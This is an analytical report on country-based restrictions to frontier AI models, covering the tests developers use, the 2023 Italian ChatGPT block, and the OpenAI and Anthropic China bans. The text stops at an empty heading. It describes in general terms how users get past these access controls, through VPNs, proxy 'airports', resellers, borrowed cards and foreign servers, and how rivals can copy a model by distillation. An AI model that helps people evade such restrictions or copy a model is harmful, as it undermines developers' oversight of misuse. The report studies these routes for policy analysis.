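# Restricting access to frontier AI models by country, and its effect on misuse

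## How and why AI developers restrict access by country

A country restriction is a rule by which a developer or government denies people or firms access to an AI model because of their location, ownership or nationality. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all exclude mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and a handful of other places. Their reasons include complying with US sanctions and keeping their models away from foreign militaries and from rivals who would copy them. The rules also shut out many students, programmers and office workers who have nothing to do with these concerns. How much misuse the rules prevent depends largely on what people do after being denied access.

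Someone in one of those places usually sees the restriction as an error message. A program that calls OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software uses a model) gets back code 403 and the words "Country, region, or territory not supported", according to OpenAI's *Error codes*. OpenAI may also block or suspend an account that someone uses from an unsupported country, and it rejects payment methods from outside its supported list, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. A customer who signed up in Paris may be unable to log in from Hong Kong, and may keep seeing the error after returning home until they clear their browser's cookies. To use Claude, a person must be physically in a supported country and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*.

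### Hosted models, weights and copies

Developers can restrict access by country because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are hosted models. A hosted model runs on computers its developer chooses, and users reach it through an app or an API. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can refuse it, record it or close the account behind it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer, so the developers of hosted models keep them secret. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. After the release, neither the company nor a government can take the files back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, and the company can't see what people do with them on their own machines. Restricting such a model by country would therefore have very little effect.

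Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends a hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object to competitors doing it without permission. Distillation requires only ordinary customer access, not the model's weights, so rules about who can be a customer directly affect copying.

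### Four tests, and whom each gets wrong

A developer that wants to exclude a country needs evidence of who belongs to it. Developers use four tests, based on location, billing, ownership and nationality.

The location test is the cheapest. It relies mainly on the user's internet address, which the developer looks up in a commercial database that maps address ranges to places. A phone number or payment card can back it up. A restriction that works this way is a country block. The databases usually identify the right country but are poor at locating users more precisely. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, checked four of them against 37,302 observations with known positions in 175 countries. The databases placed fewer than 1% in the wrong country. Many of these errors were between neighbours such as Germany and France, which does no harm here because all three developers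 serve both. But the median error was 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, against 3 to 16 km on fixed lines. Errors of that size matter when a developer excludes part of a country, as OpenAI appears to in Ukraine, which it lists "with certain exceptions", presumably the regions under Russian occupation.

Nabi and colleagues also removed addresses that looked shared or looked like exits of a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another computer, so that websites see that computer's address). Their error rate therefore covers only people who aren't hiding their location, and a developer can't use it to estimate how many users in Shanghai appear to be in Los Angeles.

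The remaining wrong-country errors are clustered because the databases assign one location to a whole range of addresses. Two of the four placed 167 observations from Fijian satellite connections in the United States. Similar errors can block many paying customers at once. In June 2025, OpenAI's API began refusing programs that ran in Google's Seoul data centre, although South Korea is a supported country. Before OpenAI fixed the problem, one developer in the forum thread *Cloud Run in asia-northeast3 Suddenly Getting 'unsupported_country_region_territory' Error from OpenAI API* got around it by running the program from another region, much as an evader would. In a similar thread, *Unsupported_country_region_territory error*, the refused servers had just moved to California. Another poster suspected that a database still listed the servers' addresses under a foreign country, which can happen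 when a block of addresses changes owner.

The billing test checks which country a payment comes from. Anthropic requires a card's billing address to match the card's country of origin, and that country to be on its list of billing locations. Someone who has moved from Hong Kong to London but still pays with a Hong Kong card would fail, while someone in Shanghai using a relative's American card might pass. The test doesn't apply to users on free plans.

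Under an ownership rule, the developer looks at who controls the customer, wherever the customer operates. Since *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic has refused firms more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies from unsupported regions. The evidence is in company registers and shareholder lists, and indirect ownership makes it laborious to collect. Suppose a Chinese group holds 60% of a holding company that holds 60% of a firm in Singapore. The group's stake in the firm is only 36%, but it controls the firm because it has a majority at each step. Anthropic's wording also includes ownership structures that subject a company to control from such a region, which seems to cover this case, but a front man who holds the shares in his own name would still be hard to spot. Meanwhile, the rule shuts out the Singapore firm's local staff, whatever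 their views of Beijing.

A nationality test requires a government document. Developers had little use for such a test until June 2026, when a US order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Some identity checks already existed. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company sometimes asks for an official ID to check eligibility, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says some users must show a physical ID and take a live selfie through an outside firm, Persona. But Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which are generally poor evidence of citizenship. A real nationality test would have to require passports or similar documents from everyone, including the citizens it is not aimed at. It would also exclude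 a Chinese citizen who has lived in Ohio for twenty years while admitting an American who works for a foreign intelligence service.

The weakness of all four tests is that they apply to an account and not to the person using it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes a related point about "know your customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking. Proposals for such checks on computing were designed for cloud companies that rent large clusters to a few identifiable clients for long training runs. Calls to a model are small and numerous, and software often generates them. An account that passes every check when it opens can later carry requests from many other people.

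### Which countries the three developers leave out

OpenAI lists the places it serves and says it publishes no list of those it does not, so readers have to work out which are missing. The table shows the places missing from OpenAI's API list (June 2026), Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* (April 2026) and Google's Gemini API list (June 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits the same places as its API list.

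| Place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | left out | left out | left out |
| Venezuela, Kosovo | left out | left out | served |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | served | left out | left out |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | served | left out | served |

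A gap in Google's column does not necessarily mean that Google refuses access, because it sends developers in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The Syrian entry is out of date, since Gemini became available in Syria without a VPN on 9 September 2026, according to *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (Deeb, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency.

### Why the gaps exist

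US law explains a good part of the first row, since Iran, Cuba and North Korea are under broad US sanctions. It cannot be the whole explanation, because all three companies are American and subject to the same law, yet their lists differ in fifteen places.

Even there, the law allows some kinds of trade under licences from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the sanctions. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Amends the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* describes a licence, in the regulations since May 2024, for certain free and paid services and software that let people in Iran communicate over the internet. Whether it covers a chatbot is a question for lawyers, and the rules change. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) records that in August 2026 the office indefinitely suspended several other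 Iranian licences, including ones for education and conferences. A company has little to earn in Iran and a lot to lose from a mistake, which is probably why all three stay out.

Syria is something of a natural experiment because President Trump ended the comprehensive sanctions on 30 June 2025, which removed much of the legal reason for the gap in access. OFAC noted at the time that most items on the Commerce Department's control list still needed a licence, though most basic civilian software did not. Goodwin's *Syria Sanctions Subside; Software, Cloud Service, and Other Export Concerns Remain* (2025) advised clients to take particular care with cloud services, including when deciding whether to keep screening users by location. The US has since withdrawn Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism, which loosens the controls further, according to Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's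 State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation*. Google opened access in Syria, but OpenAI's June list, a year after the sanctions ended, still did not include the country. When a developer asked why in the forum thread *OpenAI availability in Syria*, another poster replied that availability also depends on "legal, compliance, and operational requirements". Even after the sanctions ended, closing the gap seems to have required a decision by each company.

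China is not under comprehensive sanctions like those on Cuba, and the reasons Anthropic gives for restricting access concern national security and copying. In its 2025 announcement, the company argued that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, so a model sold to a Chinese subsidiary abroad might end up serving the military. It added that such firms could use distillation to advance their own models and compete with American ones. The security concern is about what customers do with the answers, and monitoring for harmful requests might in principle address it. The concern about copying applies even if every request is harmless. It also coincides with the company's commercial interest, which is a reason to read the argument with some care, though not a reason to think it false.

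Local regulation has also produced gaps in access, mostly temporary and in friendly countries. Google has said that it expands Gemini "in a way that's consistent with local regulations", and Android Authority's *Better late than never* (2024) reported that the Gemini app officially reached Britain and the European Union only in June 2024, after its first markets. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reported that Canada was not among the 95 countries where Anthropic opened Claude in 2023. Sanctions do not explain Canada's omission, or why OpenAI and Anthropic leave out Kosovo.

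Sometimes a country's own government blocks access to AI sites. Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, tested for this in March and April 2024 using the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into addresses. They asked more than 850,000 DNS servers around the world for the addresses of 61 AI sites and looked for false answers. In mainland China, 97% of the answers for ChatGPT were wrong, typically giving the address of an unrelated Western company, while the answers for Claude and Google's chatbot were correct. Only 0.2% of servers in Hong Kong and 0.3% in Macao blocked ChatGPT. The method detects only DNS filtering, and the results are more than two years old. But they help distinguish government blocks from company blocks, which can look identical to a user. They suggest that in 2024 both the government and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT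 in mainland China, but only OpenAI blocked it in Hong Kong.

### Give up, evade or switch

A person refused access by a developer can give up, evade the block with a VPN, a borrowed card or a reseller's account, or switch to another model. Switching, known as displacement, can increase the risk of misuse if the other model has weaker safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) or if nobody watches its use. A rival company can also distil the blocked model, by training its own model on outputs collected through accounts that look innocent, or steal the weights and run the model without an account.

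People with no bad intentions commonly evade country restrictions. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to detect signs of ChatGPT use in scientific writing and found more of them in countries where OpenAI restricts the service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access used in the research for 187 academic papers. Criminals may behave differently from these scientists, because they may have more patience for evasion or may be willing to use another model.

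A small model makes it easier to see what hangs on this. All the numbers in it are invented. Take a group of would-be misusers in a country that a developer is about to block. Of these a share g will give up, a share e will evade and a share s will switch, with g + e + s = 1. The developer catches a share d of the evaders. The substitute model is r times as useful for the harmful purpose as the blocked one, where r = 1 means just as good, and nobody polices it. The misuse that remains is then

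e(1 − d) + s·r

and the figure to compare it with is the misuse without any block. Say that the developer catches 40% of misusers when they use the service openly, which leaves 0.60.

In a favourable case, half of misusers give up (g = 0.5), a fifth evade the restriction (e = 0.2) and the rest switch to a substitute (s = 0.3). Evaders hide better than ordinary customers, so d falls to 0.25. The substitute is mediocre, with r = 0.6. Evaders then contribute 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and switchers 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so misuse falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

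Suppose instead that the misusers are determined and the substitute is good, with g = 0.1, e = 0.4, s = 0.5, r = 0.9 and d still 0.25. The evaders contribute 0.30 and the switchers 0.45, so misuse totals 0.75, more than before the block. Most of the increase comes from the switchers, because the developer used to catch four in ten of them and now can't see them at all.

If the substitute is as good as the blocked model (r = 1) and evaders are no harder to catch than open users (d = 0.4), the block reduces misuse only when 0.4s is smaller than 0.6g, meaning fewer than 1.5 people switch for every person who gives up. In the unfavourable case above, five did. With the other numbers in that case unchanged, r would have to fall below 0.6 for the block to reduce misuse.

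The values of e, d and r can change within a country. A location test that a cheap VPN defeats will raise e, whereas a passport check should lower it but place a greater burden on everyone who has to show a passport. The value of d could rise or fall, because a forged document or a card that does not match its owner is itself a clue. The value of r is probably close to 1 for a task like writing scam emails, which many models can do, and lower for the most advanced hacking. It rises whenever somebody releases a better open-weight model, and it rises for every misuser if a rival distills a blocked model and publishes the result.

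Averages also obscure differences among misusers. A bored teenager is likely to give up when blocked, but a state hacking team with a budget and a stock of foreign identities hardly ever will. A block that halves the number of misusers may therefore leave the most dangerous ones with access.

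## What users did when ChatGPT was blocked in Italy and elsewhere

OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, and that month probably provides the best evidence on how ordinary people respond to a country block. Italians had used ChatGPT freely until then, and people in neighboring France and Austria kept access throughout, so researchers could compare people who had just lost it with similar people who hadn't. They can't make this comparison for China or Iran, because OpenAI never offered ChatGPT there.

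### The order and the reopening

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, Garante Privacy, issued an emergency order that temporarily limited OpenAI's handling of personal data for ChatGPT in Italy, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it, and did not check ages although it offered the service only to people over 13. It also objected that some of ChatGPT's answers contained inaccurate personal data. None of these objections concerned what Italians might do with the model. The complaints about inaccurate data and age checks appear again in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

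OpenAI itself blocked visitors from Italy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). Italy's data protection authority then gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet conditions on privacy notices, legal basis and the rights of users and non-users (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI added a form for opting out of data processing, expanded its privacy policy and linked to it from the sign-up page (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). ChatGPT returned on 28 April (ANSA, 2023), while the authority's investigation continued.

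### Four weeks of looking for a way round

News reports at the time, such as TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*, cited a 400% rise in VPN use. The figure came from AtlasVPN, a company that sells VPNs, and S News published the underlying numbers. Italians installed the ten leading VPN apps about 4,213 times a day in March, 9,302 times on the day OpenAI announced the block, and roughly 21,000 times on 1 April, which was 404% above the March average. The increase was large, but 21,000 installs is a small number for a country of 59 million people, though it leaves out everyone who already had a VPN.

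In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the same days using independent data on daily Google searches about VPNs and daily use of Tor, a free network that hides a person's address by passing traffic through several other computers. They used other EU countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day, VPN searches were 52 points above that estimate. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so this figure doesn't show how many people searched. The gap closed over the next three days, which may have been because people had found a VPN or because they had lost interest.

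Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but the number of people entering the network through bridges, its unlisted entry points, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that these people wanted to lower the risk of being refused access to ChatGPT. That seems doubtful, because a bridge hides Tor from the user's own network but doesn't change the address OpenAI sees. Some bridge users may have been office workers whose employers block Tor.

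Searches and installs show that people tried. Whether they succeeded is easier to judge from their work, and programmers leave a public record of theirs on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared 1,786 Italian users with 6,407 in Austria and France, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

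Anything that affects all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out in the comparison. The researchers found that Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became about 50% less likely to publish a release, meaning a finished version of a program, on the first two working days of the block, after which the difference disappeared. They attributed the dip to time spent getting round the block. But total activity did not change measurably, and users who listed no organisation showed no measurable change at all. Releases are also rare. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, and on an average day some 2.4% of such users published a release, so the drop amounts to roughly two dozen missing releases over the two days.

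Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. The overall drop in output no longer appeared. Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes), while less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with wrong answers, which were common in 2023. After a correction for the large number of outcomes tested, the increase in beginners' output was at best borderline statistically significant, though project owners still accepted more of the code beginners proposed.

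In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut Italian developers' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Novices' productivity depended on ChatGPT most, the reverse of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. This longer window is a better guide to the effects of a lasting block than four days of data, although it also gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the results.

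These averages cover everyone, including developers who never used ChatGPT and those who kept it through a VPN. If u is the share of developers who used it, e the share of those users who evaded the block, and b the loss to someone who really went without, then

average loss = u × (1 − e) × b

Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. Taking such a tool away would cut output by about 21%. If ChatGPT raised output as much, a 6.4% average loss would mean that about 31% of all Italian developers were ChatGPT users who lost access and did not regain it, only four months after its launch. That looks high, so the 6.4% may be too large, or ChatGPT may have helped more than Copilot. But a loss of that size would be very hard to explain if nearly every user had got around the block, so a fair number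 of programmers seem to have gone without ChatGPT, even though they know what a VPN is.

### Signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers

In science, by contrast, Bao and colleagues found more signs of ChatGPT use in papers from blocked countries than in papers from countries with access. They could not observe use directly, so they inferred it from wording. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve", so the researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts and trained a classifier on the original and polished versions. They ran it on preprints (papers that scientists post before journal review) from two servers for biology and medicine and one used mainly in physics, mathematics and computing. They counted a paper as lacking access only if none of its authors worked in a country that OpenAI served.

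The classifier makes mistakes, and the papers it flagged from before ChatGPT's release give an idea of how many. In biology and medicine, the error rate was only slightly higher for papers from blocked countries such as China (2.35%) than for those from open ones (2.01%). On the other server, it was higher for papers from open countries (4.45% against 2.77%), which if anything makes the later gap look smaller than it was.

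By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access. Over the whole period, the rate of detected use was higher in blocked countries, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on the other server, after adjusting for each paper's field and month. In the first ten weeks after launch, when ChatGPT was the only widely available chatbot of its kind, the rates did not differ significantly on either server. More than 80% of the papers from blocked countries were Chinese, so these results mostly describe China.

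Language is the obvious alternative explanation for the higher use in blocked countries. A biologist in Wuhan who has to publish in a foreign language has more use for a polishing tool than one in Boston, and Chinese use might have been even higher without the block. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the blocked ones. This makes language a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a real effect of the block, because Chinese scientists may have wanted the tool more than Korean or Japanese ones did, and nobody can observe how much they would have used it without the block.

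The authors may also have used a different model. The gap opened before Baidu released Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, to the general public at the end of August 2023, so Chinese models can't have caused it initially, though they could have contributed later. Scientists in open countries may also have used ChatGPT for code or reading but not for their abstracts, which would make them look like non-users. And an editing firm in Singapore that polished a Chinese team's abstract with ChatGPT would leave the same traces as the team itself, so the classifier can't be used to determine who typed the request.

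Programmers in blocked countries do not show the same lead as scientists. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions (short blocks of code) and applied it to the GitHub work of 200,000 developers. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 11.7% of these functions in China and 15.4% in Russia, against 30.1% in the United States and between 21% and 25% in India, France and Germany. Many factors besides access could explain the gap, including how many firms and developers in each country had adopted AI tools. The contrast with science may be because polishing an abstract takes only a few short requests, which a borrowed account and an unreliable VPN can handle. A coding assistant sends requests all day, so each interruption disrupts the work more.

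### How many people evade in China and Iran

In China, getting past a foreign company's block usually means getting past the government's filtering as well, and a large underground trade sells the means to do both. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 3,431 active sites selling subscriptions to these services, which Chinese users call airports. In an August 2025 test of 15 services from a server in Beijing, 13 reached both ChatGPT and Claude, and 10 reached Gemini. The test checked only whether the sites were available, and a new user would still need an account.

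Habib and colleagues also surveyed 1,667 people in China who regularly get round censorship, 55% of whom used proxy services known as airports. Those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. The researchers recruited through channels for people interested in circumvention, so the survey is useful for estimating what evasion costs but not how common it is.

The best source on how many people in China use VPNs is a leak of internal reports from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang in 2023. Earlier estimates ranged from 3% to 30% of China's internet users. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) uses the reports to estimate VPN use in the region. On an average day, about 48,000 internet addresses there connected to Google, which China blocks. The paper doubles this number to allow for missing networks, which gives a minimum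 of about 100,000 VPN users, or 0.4% of the population. For the upper end, it notes that foreign traffic of every kind made up only about 4% of the total. It concludes that the share of VPN users in Xinjiang was in the low single digits, and probably still in single digits elsewhere in China even if people there used VPNs two or three times as much.

Xinjiang is the most heavily policed region in the country, and people there have good reason to be afraid. The upper end is also uncertain, because 4% of traffic is not 4% of people. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions uses far less data than someone who watches videos. VPN figures also miss people who reach a blocked model through a paid reseller. Still, if the true share is anywhere near that range, the scientists are a very unusual group, since perhaps one in five Chinese abstracts showed signs of ChatGPT use while perhaps one person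 in thirty in the country used a VPN.

In Iran, by contrast, more than 80% of people use a VPN, according to *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), because their government blocks YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and much else. Someone who already uses a VPN to watch YouTube can usually get past an AI company's location check at no extra cost. The figure covers VPN use in general and doesn't measure how many Iranians use ChatGPT. Most of those VPNs were probably little help during the nationwide shutdowns of 2026, which cut off most of the internet.

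There seem to be no comparable numbers for Hong Kong, where OpenAI itself blocks access. In *The true (sort of) story about VPNs in China, part 2*, a post on the blog Language Log, a professor at a Hong Kong university describes routinely using ChatGPT through a VPN.

### What this says about misuse

The scientists and programmers in these studies had little reason to hide their output. Scientists post abstracts under their own names and list their universities, and programmers publish code on a public site. A fraud ring in Shanghai doesn't publish its work, so researchers have no collection of its documents to run a classifier on. The studies give a rough idea of how many ordinary users evade a block, but they can't show whether criminals or spies evade it at the same rate.

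If an ordinary user can get around the location check for about three dollars a month, the cost will not stop anyone who expects to earn money from a scam or is paid by a government to misuse the model. Monitoring might, because misusers, unlike someone polishing an abstract, have to keep an account open while making requests the developer watches for.

### Who pays

Three dollars matters more to a student than to a fraud ring, and getting around a block also takes effort. In interviews for *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), many Chinese university students said that limited access and the cost of paid versions had led them to rely on domestic chatbots, while some used VPNs or shared accounts. Mainland students often buy several VPN subscriptions and rotate between them because the connections fail, according to the Hong Kong professor on Language Log.

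Airport customers also have to trust operators they don't know. They typically register with a phone number or email address and pay through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which the government can monitor. Many of the services censor content themselves. Nine of the 15 that Habib and colleagues tested blocked overseas news outlets.

In Italy, the block probably affected people at work the most. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so a programmer could evade the block on a laptop at home and still not have ChatGPT at the office.

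## The China bans of OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever officially offered its models in mainland China. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API requests from China that it had often let through. In September 2025, Anthropic announced an ownership rule that shut out Chinese-controlled companies wherever they were based. The two companies still disagree about the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups, and much of the argument over both bans is about those customers.

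### OpenAI's notice of June 2024

On 24 June 2024, developers in China began receiving an e-mail from OpenAI saying that their API traffic "originates from a region that is currently unsupported" (Futu News, 2024). OpenAI would block such traffic from 9 July, and organisations that wanted to keep using the API would have to connect from a supported country. Yicai Global reported that Hong Kong and Macao were also not on the supported list.

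OpenAI gave no reason beyond location. Its spokeswoman mentioned only "additional steps" against traffic from unsupported regions, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), which described the move as enforcing an existing policy. Chinese newspapers speculated that the reasons were legal compliance and data security, and noted that the US Treasury had just published draft rules on American investment in Chinese AI. Those rules covered investment and would not have stopped OpenAI from selling API access.

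Many developers in China were already sending their requests through proxies and servers abroad, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. OpenAI could only write to customers whose traffic it had traced to China, so the notice probably reached the less careful developers. Those customers could, in effect, infer from the notice how to avoid the ban. A company with a server in Singapore could route its Shanghai staff's requests through that server, and a location test would not detect it.

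Some recipients who wanted to comply struggled to do so. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who tried to block visitors from unsupported regions but couldn't tell which of the several API keys he used for different projects had carried traffic from those regions.

Larger companies could keep access more easily through Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest investor, which sold the same models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft said at the time that nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China, who used models running in data centres outside the mainland. A business with an Azure contract could therefore keep using GPT-4 legitimately, while a student or a two-person start-up with an ordinary OpenAI key could not.

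Within a day, two Chinese rivals, Alibaba and the Tencent-backed start-up Zhipu AI, posted notices encouraging OpenAI's customers to switch to their models. Zhipu made a similar offer to Claude's customers in September 2025.

### What China's own rules already prevented

Most people in China noticed little effect from the bans because their own government already blocked ChatGPT. Berger and Shavitt found in the spring of 2024 that this filtering affected nearly every lookup of the site in mainland China.

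China also licenses chatbots. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, these services need approval before launch, and the first year's approvals went to Chinese models. The regulator can also order technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. A mainland firm that rebranded ChatGPT and sold it to the public would therefore have faced trouble with Chinese regulators regardless of OpenAI's actions.

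But the measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public in the mainland. A software team could use OpenAI's models to write code, and an app maker could build on them for customers in Europe. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* called the API a back door for such developers, and they were the ones who lost access in July 2024. GZERO Media also noted that no government on either side had forced OpenAI's decision, and thought it was probably a precaution.

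It is hard to say how much Chinese users lost in the cut-off, because they had been hiding their location before it, some kept access through Azure, and Chinese models were improving quickly in the same months. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said how many organisations it blocked.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic announced its rule on 4 September 2025, saying that companies from restricted regions were still using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the number of such subsidiaries in Singapore was growing. The rule took effect immediately and also covered customers who reached Claude through a cloud provider, the kind of route that OpenAI's cut-off had left open. In TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled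 firms amid AI security concerns*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, called it the first formal public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to act, whatever the personal views of their staff. It named no statute, but the one usually cited is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Its reach over a subsidiary abroad is open to dispute. If the argument is right, it justifies judging companies by their owners and ignoring their location, because the pressure comes through the parent company.

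Anthropic's ban is meant to prevent military use of Claude, but its announcement gave no example of such use. The size of the risk depends on how much more a military contractor in China could do with Claude than with the Chinese models it can already use.

Another reason for the ownership rule is to prevent distillation, although Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* already forbid all customers to train competing models on Claude. The rule adds a precaution, on the theory that breaches are hard to detect and Chinese groups are more likely to commit them. It is broad enough to also exclude, for example, a Chinese-owned shipping company in Rotterdam that does not develop AI.

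The last reason is competition. Anthropic said that these firms could use its models to compete globally with "trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries", a group that includes Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released an advanced model early in 2025. The rule fits both his political views and his company's commercial interests, so it is difficult to tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

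An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban's effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and acknowledged that some of the business would go to competitors. Anthropic had said that week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. If the executive meant an annual figure, a loss of $200 million would be about 4% of that. Cook expected only a modest commercial effect because Chinese groups were already choosing local models.

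Anthropic does not list weak enforcement of intellectual property in China among its reasons, although a company worried about copying might naturally mention it. OpenAI and Google don't seem to have given it as a reason for their restrictions either. The omission makes some sense for an ownership rule, since its main targets are companies in places like Singapore, where courts have a good reputation for enforcing contracts.

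### A 33% stake that is also control

Anthropic's 50% test counts indirect ownership. With a chain of companies that needs a method, and Anthropic published none.

Take a Chinese parent that owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which in turn owns 55% of a third company. Multiplying the stakes gives the parent's share of the third company's profits:

0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

If the stakes are multiplied, the parent holds a minority and the third company may use Claude. If each link is judged separately, the third company is barred, because a majority at each step lets the parent choose the third company's board. Multiplying the stakes also makes the rule easy to evade. With four links of 51% each, the parent's share of the last company falls below 7%, but it still controls every company in the chain.

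Anthropic's wording supports the link-by-link answer, mainly because its central sentence is about control. It bars organisations if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region, and adds that this "includes" firms above the 50% line, so a firm below the line can still fall under the rule. The contract also supports this reading, since a clause on interpretation stops the word "including" from limiting what comes before it. The version in force since 12 November 2026 is more explicit. It covers any entity in which people or organisations in an unsupported region own a majority stake or have control, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called this a clarification, but the 2025 announcement mentioned only ownership by companies, and the new text adds people.

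The US Treasury has long had a 50% rule for sanctions, and its method is public. A company automatically falls under sanctions if sanctioned parties together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. A stake held through another company counts in full if sanctioned parties own at least half of that company, and otherwise doesn't count. Control without ownership doesn't trigger the rule. The table applies both rules to five structures. The Treasury column treats every Chinese owner as sanctioned, including the two unrelated companies in the last row.

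| What the Chinese parent holds | Multiplied share | Treasury's 50% rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of a firm that owns 55% of the customer | 33% | covered | covered, through control |
| Exactly half of the customer, a joint venture | 50% | covered | below the ownership line; depends on control |
| 40% of the customer, plus 40% of a firm that owns another 40% | 56% | not covered | covered if stakes are multiplied; otherwise depends on control |
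| 30% of the shares but 70% of the votes | 30% | not covered | covered, through control |
| 20%, with two unrelated Chinese companies holding 20% each | 20% (60% together) | covered | probably covered, though no one company has control |

Multiplication is the stricter method only in the third row. The parent's 40% holding in the intermediate firm adds nothing under the Treasury's approach but adds 16 percentage points when the stakes are multiplied.

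Anthropic's rule depends on where a parent company has its headquarters, as well as on how much of a subsidiary it owns. The rule covers subsidiaries controlled by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, regardless of who its shareholders are. A rule that traced shares back to their ultimate owners might not cover the company, since ByteDance has said that global investors hold about 60% of it.

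### How Anthropic checks ownership

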